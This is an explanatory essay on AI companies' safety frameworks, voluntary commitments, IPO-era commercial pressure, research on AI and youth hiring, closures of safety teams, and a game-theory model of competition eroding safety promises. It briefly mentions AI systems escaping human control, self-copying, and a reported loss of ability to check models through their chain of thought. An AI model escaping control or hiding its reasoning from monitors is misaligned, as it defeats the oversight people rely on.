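# Safety promises and commercial pressure at AI companies: the criticism, the evidence and the proposals for independent oversight in a time of mass layoffs

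## AI companies, their safety promises and the market they sell into

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, "frontier AI" meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). A model can therefore drop out of the category when newer models surpass it.

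Leading AI companies say that safety comes first. Their critics reply that the companies base release decisions on speed and revenue, and that the public, including people who lose their jobs, suffers the consequences. To judge between them, readers need to know something about how the companies build models, exactly what they have promised, and how much money depends on the result.

### From training to deployment

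A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The company adjusts them by training the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, using specialised chips. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour so that it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests.

Testing overlaps with all this. Some tests measure how useful the model is. Others check whether it is dangerous, for example whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testers also deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming. Deployment comes next, which means putting the model to use. The public sees this when customers get access, but a company can also deploy a model internally, to write code or do research, well before anyone outside has heard of it.

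Safety work can slow a model's development and release at almost any stage. A company can put off a training run until it has secured its computers against theft of the weights, or pause the run to test the partly trained model. Once training ends, outside testers need time with the model, and if they find a problem, the engineers have to build a filter or retrain it. After release, the company can still withdraw the model. All of this costs money, since a delay before training leaves expensive chips idle and a delay before release gives customers a reason to buy from a competitor.

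### How a company writes its rules down

A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve developers had one by the end of 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier comparison of three frameworks, describes tests during training and before and after deployment, and conditions under which the developer would halt.

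An invented rule shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a company publishes this:

*If a model, working alone, breaks into three or more of our ten practice networks, then we will not release it until our filters stop 99 of every 100 hacking requests in a trial by an outside team. If the filters are not ready, we will train nothing more capable until they are.*

The risk threshold is the test result at which the framework requires new safeguards or a halt, here three networks out of ten. The filters are the safeguard. The last sentence is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready.

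The rule leaves much to the company's discretion. The company builds the practice networks, decides how many attempts the model gets and counts the results. (A model that breaks into two networks on its first try might break into four with ten tries.) Nothing in the rule prevents the company from rewriting it next month. Real frameworks are often looser than this one. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticizes some for lacking numerical thresholds. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The last sentence of the invented rule is therefore probably stricter than anything those four now promise.

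Companies publish a model card, which some call a system card, with a model to report its abilities, limits and safety test results. The company's safety framework defines in advance what counts as dangerous. Outsiders who want to know whether the company followed the framework usually start by comparing it with the card, though the company wrote both documents.

### What the companies promised governments

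Companies have also made promises to governments. These are voluntary commitments: public promises that carry no legal penalty if a company breaks them. The first large set dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight items with the Biden administration. In the text of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

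1. test models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber dangers, for the ability to copy themselves, and for harms to society such as bias;
2. work toward sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
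5. develop watermarks or similar means of telling when AI made a sound or an image;
6. publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, safety tests and effects on society;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support training for students and workers.

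The sixth item is in effect a promise to publish model cards. Only the eighth mentions workers, as people who should learn to benefit from AI. No item sets a risk threshold or requires a company to withhold a model, although the White House's introduction to the list refers to a duty to ensure products are safe before public release.

The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where an item concerned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that for the September group the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether companies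 kept their promises. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some items called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

Thresholds and pauses entered the picture a few months later. In guidance of October 2023 the UK government described companies fixing risk thresholds beforehand, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause development or deployment if the safeguards were not in place. At Seoul in May 2024 this became a promise. Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed, and more joined by February 2025, as the publication record of the UK government's *Frontier AI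 Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows. Under the Seoul commitments the companies agreed to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before and during deployment;
- define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable";
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework that explains how they will do this;
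- answer for carrying it out, and be open with outsiders, governments among them, about how they do so.

The online reference Longterm Wiki calls the agreement the first of its kind across several countries. The agreement went further than the White House list because a company that kept its word would sometimes have to give up a product. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, and the text has no legal force. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory rules and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

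### The market

The most detailed public accounts of a frontier company's finances come from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it had to file with the US securities regulator in October 2026 in order to sell shares. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of the year, about 13.5 times the $1.2 billion of a year earlier. The net loss for the same period was $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares had gained value. The operating loss, which is closer to what people usually mean by a loss, was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion, and the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

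The filing also shows that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three compete with Anthropic for users, so customers can easily switch if it delays a model. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. For the first half of the year, that share would be about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, which gives a rough idea of the income at stake when a company decides how strictly to police its customers.

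OpenAI has published nothing comparable. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, August 2026) reported that Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

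Spending plans are much larger than any of these revenues. Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion to be spent over five years on scaling AI, mostly on computing. Mills (2026) cites this forecast in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* and concludes that frontier companies must earn a profit on that investment, and so must stay ahead of their competitors. The forecast covers the whole industry, but individual companies have also made large commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attached a "$441 billion asterisk" to Anthropic's results because of its commitments. That is more than thirteen years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. Commitments of this size make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast, as it has so far.

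The companies are turning to the stock market to pay for all this. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It released the public version on 26 October, amid press reports of a target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Nervousness about AI had already left Anthropic's as the only remaining technology listing of the autumn, according to *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*.

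AI shares fell sharply on 5 November. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% and the Philadelphia index of chip makers about 12.3%, its worst day since March 2020. A main cause was the US midterm elections, which left investors fearing that the new Congress and local governments would restrict data centres. The bank UBS estimated that building moratoria could affect about 30% of the new US capacity planned for 2028. These figures come from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, in *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* (2026). Some potential investors began to discuss valuing Anthropic at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from expectations of up to $2 trillion in early October, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *AI抛售潮冲击Anthropic IPO，潜在估值预期下调至1.2万亿—1.3万亿美元* (2026). Others doubted that a November IPO could go ahead, four people familiar with the discussions told Reuters for *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026).

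Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its proposed range, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed up 17% at just over $97, while US indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). OpenAI expects to be ready for its own listing in 2027.

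It is not clear that shareholders now set Anthropic's release dates. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", as Axios explained in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In its prospectus, the company also warns that staff, many of whom joined for the safety mission, may leave if they come to think it is not living up to that mission. A reputation for caution can be worth money, but it is harder to say whether it is worth as much as an early release.

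### The critics and their questions

Former employees are among the best-known critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely, and that the top companies should stop putting their computing power into better models. Among campaign groups, the Future of Life Institute publishes an index graded by a panel that includes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The index concludes that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". Academics such as Wang and colleagues ask more modestly that promises be precise enough for an outsider to verify. Unions are mainly concerned with jobs. Politicians are responding to voters, and Axios was already describing Democrats as attentive to popular discontent with AI in June 2026, five months before the elections that frightened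 investors.

These people want different things, and a company could satisfy some of them while angering the rest. They also have opponents outside the companies. President Trump has said that he will not slow AI down, and Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale the models safely. Others expect the threat of lawsuits or prosecution to keep companies careful. The leading companies have begun to propose more outside checks on their own work.

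The dispute raises three questions. The first is whether there is a gap between what a company says it will do for safety and what it does when it builds and releases models. A company that promises little and keeps its word has no gap, however dangerous its models may be. The second is whether competition and revenue cause any such gap, or whether it has more ordinary causes, such as rules that companies wrote before they knew what their models would be able to do. The third is who could close it. An external evaluator tests a model or investigates how it behaved, an auditor checks whether a company followed a stated standard, and legislators and courts can attach penalties. Mills reports that some people already distrust the existing evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share funders with it. In the strict sense, oversight is independent only if the company does not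 control who does the checking, how they are paid, what they are told or what they can say.

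## What the public interest covers, and how layoffs enter the argument

Critics who accuse AI companies of putting revenue before the public interest mean different things by that term. Some worry that a model could help start an epidemic. Others worry about teenagers who confide in chatbots, or about clerks whose employers would rather replace them with software.

### Three readings of "public-interest AI safety"

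In its narrowest sense, safety means preventing catastrophes such as mass death from an engineered disease, an attack that shuts down hospitals or power grids, or an AI system escaping human control. Former insiders such as Daniel Kokotajlo mostly use the word this way, and so do the companies when they write rules for themselves. Under this definition, a company should do roughly what the Seoul commitments describe, by setting thresholds for severe risks and not releasing a model if it cannot keep the risks below them. Unemployment does not count toward these thresholds, so a model that could do the work of every bookkeeper in Europe would not cross one for that reason.

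A broader reading of safety adds harm to users and to people who never chose to use the product, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool or a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. Consumer-protection officials and civil rights groups tend to read safety this way. So do families like the Raines, who sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide. They want a company to test its product on the kinds of people who will use it, fix or withdraw features that hurt them, and pay for injuries.

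The widest reading of the public interest includes jobs and how the gains from AI are shared. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group sharply critical of the industry, treats the companies' power over work, public services and the economy as a harm in itself. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, wants workers to bargain over how employers introduce AI. Labour groups also ask for notice, retraining and a share of the gains. They address many of these demands to employers and governments, and only some to the companies that build the models.

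The companies' mission statements best fit the widest reading of the public interest. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI in terms of labour, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But the rules that could stop a release fall under the narrowest reading, so a company that never promised to protect jobs has not broken a safety promise when jobs disappear. It may have fallen short of its mission, but outsiders can't check a mission statement the way they can check a threshold.

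Layoffs enter the argument through three claims that people often treat as one: that AI products displace workers, that technology companies cut staff to pay for AI, and that layoffs remove the people who do safety work. Any of these could be true while the other two are false.

### Do AI products displace workers?

Economists can rarely observe a firm replacing a worker with AI, so they usually rate occupations by "exposure", roughly how far a language model could do or speed up the tasks involved. They then check whether employment in highly exposed occupations has fallen behind the rest since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. High exposure doesn't necessarily put a job at risk. A translator who works twice as fast may lose half the work, or cheaper translation may bring in more customers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury regards the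 net effect as still uncertain because AI can both replace labour and raise demand for it.

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which handles payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The study follows a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

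They found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three.

The study's headline figure, a 19% gap, comes from these two numbers and is easy to misread. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 by June 2026. If their number had grown as fast as that of their less exposed peers, there would have been 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. So nearly half of the gap reflects growth in other occupations. A young person who becomes an electrician instead of a junior programmer widens the gap by lowering one count and raising the other, even if they are never unemployed.

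Still, the gap is growing. By the same measure, it was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show nothing comparable. The change came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with no noticeable rise in the number they let go. Base pay has barely changed.

Some of the evidence that AI is causing the declines comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The economists used these records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work alongside it, and the declines are concentrated in the first group. The gap also remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They suggest that AI is good at the codified knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is mainly what new graduates have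 to offer, and worse at the tacit knowledge that people pick up through years of practice.

The same economists give reasons for doubt. Some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, which could mean that graduates are having a bad few years for some other reason. But if AI replaces the skills that graduates learn, controlling for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. In a companion article, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

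These doubts mostly concern the size of the effect. They do less to explain why the losses are concentrated among young workers in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, or why the losses keep growing. According to a review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

A larger estimate, of about 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that launched with money from two dozen major companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Their researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, compared with actual employment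 of about 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off. They're not being hired in the first ..."

The 1.5 million jobs are a shortfall against the old trend, not jobs that people lost, so the figure depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued. A firmer figure is the fall in white-collar employment of about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may have contributed. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. This is consistent with an effect of AI, though the average may be high because those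 industries hired unusually many juniors in 2021 and 2022.

White-collar employment fell nationally while employment in the most exposed occupations in the ADP data grew, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. They cover overlapping but different groups of jobs, over periods that start five months apart. More importantly, the ADP panel includes only firms that stayed in it throughout, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that these firms grew faster than employers in general, as measured by national statistics.

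*Generative AI*, a study by the French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with the bank's own survey of how firms use AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include translators and journalists, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The researchers put the shortfall at about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

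Departures of young workers also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. A firm that loses fewer people has fewer posts to fill, whether or not it uses AI, so the fall in hiring is not by itself evidence that AI is replacing workers. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The survey could have missed a small effect, but widespread replacement would have been hard to miss. French firms do expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, according to an analysis by Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France of a survey of some 7,000 firms from early 2026.

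Evidence from Canada gives the least support to the claim that AI is displacing workers. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not determine whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or the trade dispute with the United States. Hiring has fallen in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in their number of employees, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. MoneySense reported that a later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring.

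The Bank of Canada did find that since 2019, unemployed workers in highly exposed occupations have had increasing trouble finding a new job compared with those in less exposed ones. The rates at which the two groups lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal. But the gap in finding jobs began to grow three years before ChatGPT was released, so AI chatbots cannot have started it.

In the United States, France and Canada, the problem appears in hiring and hardly at all in dismissals. AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some office occupations, though nobody has established by how much. The evidence does not show that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work. If AI is making these occupations harder to enter, most of the people harmed never had the job, so they will not appear in any count of layoffs.

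### Do technology companies cut staff to pay for AI?

A company can also cut jobs that no model can do, because it wants the money for chips. Critics often point to Meta, which cut about 8,000 jobs in 2026. In January of that year, it had told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion, much of it for AI. Assuming each job cost $400,000 a year, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year, less than 3% of the lower figure. Layoffs on this scale cannot pay for the data centres, but they can soften the effect of the spending on reported profits, and a company whose investors are nervous about that spending has reason to show savings. This motive is plausible for Meta, but it is hard to prove at any company because managers seldom say which expense a layoff was meant to offset.

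Layoff totals do not settle the matter, partly because of how trackers compile them. The website Layoffs.fyi adds up job cuts at technology companies from press reports and company announcements, whatever the reason, so its totals don't show why workers lost their jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US employers in all industries announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It counts planned cuts, some of which companies later scale back, and misses unannounced ones. For 2025, the firm counted about 55,000 announced cuts for which employers cited AI, out of roughly 1.2 million, or less than 5%.

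Even the figure of 55,000 relies on employers' own statements that AI was the reason for the layoffs. An employer that hired too many people when borrowing was cheap, lost customers or made a bad acquisition may credit AI instead because that sounds better to shareholders. When the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, nearly half its staff, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools. But Block had also roughly tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2022. Outsiders cannot know how many of the 4,000 would have kept their jobs without AI.

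Amazon's layoffs show how hard it can be to tell whether AI is behind job cuts. When the company announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it emphasized to staff how AI was transforming business. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that neither money nor AI was the main reason, at least for the moment, and that the company had built up too many layers of management.

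The Financial Times found that shares in companies that cited AI for their job cuts lagged the Nasdaq. If AI had really let these firms do the same work with far fewer people, one might expect investors to reward them. The finding suggests that some were struggling businesses looking for a respectable explanation. It is not conclusive, because firms that cut jobs for any reason are often already in trouble, and a company's shares can lag an index even if it is replacing people with AI as it says. Employers can also understate AI's role in job cuts if they fear angering their remaining staff or politicians.

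### Do the cuts remove people who do safety work?

This claim matters most for the dispute over safety promises, since a company needs people to carry them out. It has precedents at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed most of a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people at its peak and seven after a reorganisation the previous autumn, and that a manager had told the team that company leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said that the number of people working on responsible AI across the company had grown. Later in 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and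 moved most of the members to generative AI products.

These teams worked largely on bias, misuse and product design, so their loss matters mainly for harm to users and third parties. The same is true of the cuts at TikTok. In 2025 the company put several hundred trust-and-safety jobs in Britain at risk and moved to close a moderation team of about 150 in Berlin, shifting work to other offices, contractors and AI. Further trust-and-safety cuts followed in 2026. TikTok said automated systems already made about 85% of its removals. Unions answered that software misses what experienced moderators catch. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, trains large AI models, but the people who lost their jobs checked users' videos, so their dismissal is not evidence about how anyone tests a frontier model.

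Meta is a closer example. In October 2025 it laid off staff in its risk organisation, who reviewed new products for privacy and legal problems, and said that automated checks could now do much of their work. This case involves all three claims, because a developer that was spending heavily on AI replaced people with automation, and those people checked for risk. The change may or may not have made the checks worse, since software may do routine reviews well. An outsider would need the error rates from before and after to judge, and Meta has not published them.

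OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. It dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in May 2024, its AGI readiness team in October 2024, and a small mission alignment team in February 2026. Some of these closures followed their leaders' resignations. OpenAI reassigned many members and said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. That may be true, but a researcher who moves into a product group reports to someone with a release date to meet, so the company can keep all its safety staff and still lose a source of objections.

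There is good evidence that frontier AI companies have closed safety teams, but little evidence that they have dismissed safety researchers in large numbers. Outsiders could judge this more easily if the companies regularly published how many people do safety work, what share of staff they make up, and whom they report to.

### Whether job loss counts against a developer's safety record

Developers can argue that the employer decides to dismiss someone, or not to hire, and could have used the same model to expand. Spreadsheet programs reduced some firms' need for bookkeepers, but that did not make them unsafe products. Widening "safety" to cover unemployment as well as epidemics would also create a practical problem. A company could offset a weak biological test with a generous retraining fund, and readers would learn less about either risk from a combined grade.

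The spreadsheet comparison has a weakness, because the makers of spreadsheets did not describe their goal as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He presented this as a warning that governments and other companies were too reluctant to give, but his company also sells to the employers concerned. Someone who foresees a harm and keeps profiting from the product that would cause it has at least some responsibility for what happens, even if another person makes the final decision.

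Developers also influence whether customers use AI to automate work or to assist workers. They choose which tasks to train for, whether a product needs a person's approval before it acts, and whether to sell it as a way to improve work or to cut payroll. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that young workers lose out mainly where people hand tasks over to AI, those choices affect young workers' prospects. But customers make choices too, and can use a tool meant to assist staff to run a department with half as many people.

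Assessments of AI companies should judge how well a company prevents catastrophe separately from how well it serves the wider public interest. Job losses should not count against a company in the first judgement, because they don't show whether it tests its models properly or would hold one back. They do belong in the second, which the leading companies invite when they claim to work for humanity. Some of their obligations to the wider public can be checked. The signatories of the 2023 White House commitments promised to support training for workers, and a company that predicts mass unemployment can release the usage data that would let others test the prediction. Anthropic already releases some of its usage data, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in their research.

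### Proposals about jobs, and where they stand

Most proposals for helping displaced workers would require little of AI developers. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash compensation and to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that governments should help workers now, even though the pace of job losses is uncertain. DG Trésor wants public authorities to support both the adoption of AI and workers who have to change occupation. These are still proposals, and they depend on knowing who is losing work and where.

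Official statistics are poorly suited to measuring how AI affects employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from a private payroll company because the main federal surveys either do not record workers' age and detailed occupation together or have samples too small to follow young people in jobs exposed to AI. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps the data the US government already collects.

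Mandatory reporting is meant to fill the gap. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, and the department would publish the results. Companies would also have to report hires and retraining due to AI, and positions they had decided not to fill because of it. The unfilled positions matter most, since the evidence points to an effect on hiring. They are also the hardest to verify, because an employer can say it no longer needed the post. The bill will lapse if both chambers of Congress have not passed it by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

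New York has already tried something simpler. Since March 2025, its form for advance notice of mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if automation, including AI, is among the causes. Bloomberg reported that no employer ticked it in the first months. Those layoffs may have had nothing to do with AI. But a company that names AI to impress investors may not want to name it to a labour department, and the employer decides whether to tick the box. A reporting law would need some way to check employers' answers, such as comparing them with what the companies tell shareholders, and a penalty for false ones.

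## The argument that competition and revenue override safety promises

An employer in New York that leaves the automation box unticked loses nothing by it. Critics of the AI companies have a similar worry about safety promises. A company keeps a promise while it is cheap, they argue, and gives way once the promise stands between a finished model and its customers. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

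1. Safety work costs a company time or sales.
2. Rivals and investors punish a company that pays this cost alone.
3. No outside body makes every company pay it.
4. Therefore a company gives way on a safety promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

The fourth line does not follow from the other three, which establish only that a company has a reason to break its promise. People sometimes act against such reasons, so the argument needs a further premise, that companies do what is in their financial interest.

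Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a version of this argument in July 2024. Gallagher summarises their reasoning in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Training runs cost billions of dollars, and the investors and computing companies that pay for them will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. A company whose leaders put caution first would risk losing the money and the chips, and with them its place at the frontier. The companies that stay in the race are therefore those whose leaders act as if profit came first, whether or not they are greedy. Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety frameworks "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to the companies' safety policies, makes the same argument and says it does not depend on anyone's negligence. Holden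 Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has described similar pressure from inside the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo's view is harsher. He thinks nobody can scale AI safely, so in his view a company could keep every promise and still be doing wrong.

The media scholar Nick Couldry blames profit-seeking itself. His main example in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026) is a September blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was gradually losing the ability to check its models by reading their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. He proposed that companies pace recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving themselves, rather than calling for a halt. He called this "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry regards this reasoning as a symptom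 of profit-seeking. He argues that if companies develop very powerful computing almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency, it will inevitably conflict with what people need, including their survival.

On Couldry's version of the argument, even a company with no rivals would presumably cut corners, because harm to strangers does not reduce its profits. A rule that bound every company equally would address much of Hermle and Leicht's concern, but on Couldry's view the companies' purpose would have to change. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) describes a model developed for a different purpose. Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built Apertus as a public good, on public computers and with licensed data. But Apertus is well behind the most capable models, so its makers have never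 had to choose between holding it back and losing a market.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model and promised to hold it back for three months of safety tests. The figures below are invented profits, with A's first in each pair.

| | B delays | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A ships** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each promised to delay a product for safety reasons. If B delays, A earns 10 by delaying too and 14 by shipping. If B ships, A earns 4 by delaying and 7 by shipping. A therefore earns more by shipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both ship and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each by keeping their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company wants an unsafe product. The figures leave out any harm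 to the public.

Suppose there is a penalty for shipping before the tests are complete. The expected penalty, L, is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Shipping alone now earns the company 14 − L, and shipping alongside the rival earns it 7 − L.

- If B delays, A does better to delay when 10 > 14 − L, so when L > 4.
- If B ships, A does better to delay when 4 > 7 − L, so when L > 3.

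When L exceeds 4, delay is best whatever the rival does, so both companies wait and earn 10. When L is between 3 and 4, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other. The likely result of this weaker enforcement is that one company ships and accepts the penalty, while the more careful one waits and earns 4 instead of 10.

A penalty also has to be much larger than L if companies usually escape it. If a company had a one in ten chance of paying, the penalty would have to exceed 40, nearly three times what a company earns by shipping alone.

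The example assumes that the companies face this choice only once. In practice they release models every few months, and a company can answer a rival's broken promise by dropping its own. If only one company ships early, it gains 4 in that round. If its rival then ships early every time, both earn 7 a round instead of 10, and after two rounds the first company has lost more than it gained. Repeated releases can therefore keep both companies cautious without a regulator, as long as each can see what the other is doing and expects the competition to continue.

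Neither condition seems certain to hold in this industry. A company can use a model internally without telling anyone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the first company to do so stays ahead permanently, the fear of losing later rounds will not restrain any company in this one.

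### Safety as a selling point

The simplest way to resist the argument is to deny its first premise. A bank will not pay for an AI agent that invents account balances, and much of the training that made chatbots less erratic also made them worth buying. A company that delays a release for testing also earns more from customers who prefer a tested model.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September that innovation and safety do not conflict and that no new laws are necessary, according to 澎湃新闻's *黄仁勋再次发声反对AI减速* (2026). Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he offered his own company as a comparison later that month, on a New York Times podcast with Ezra Klein. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design.

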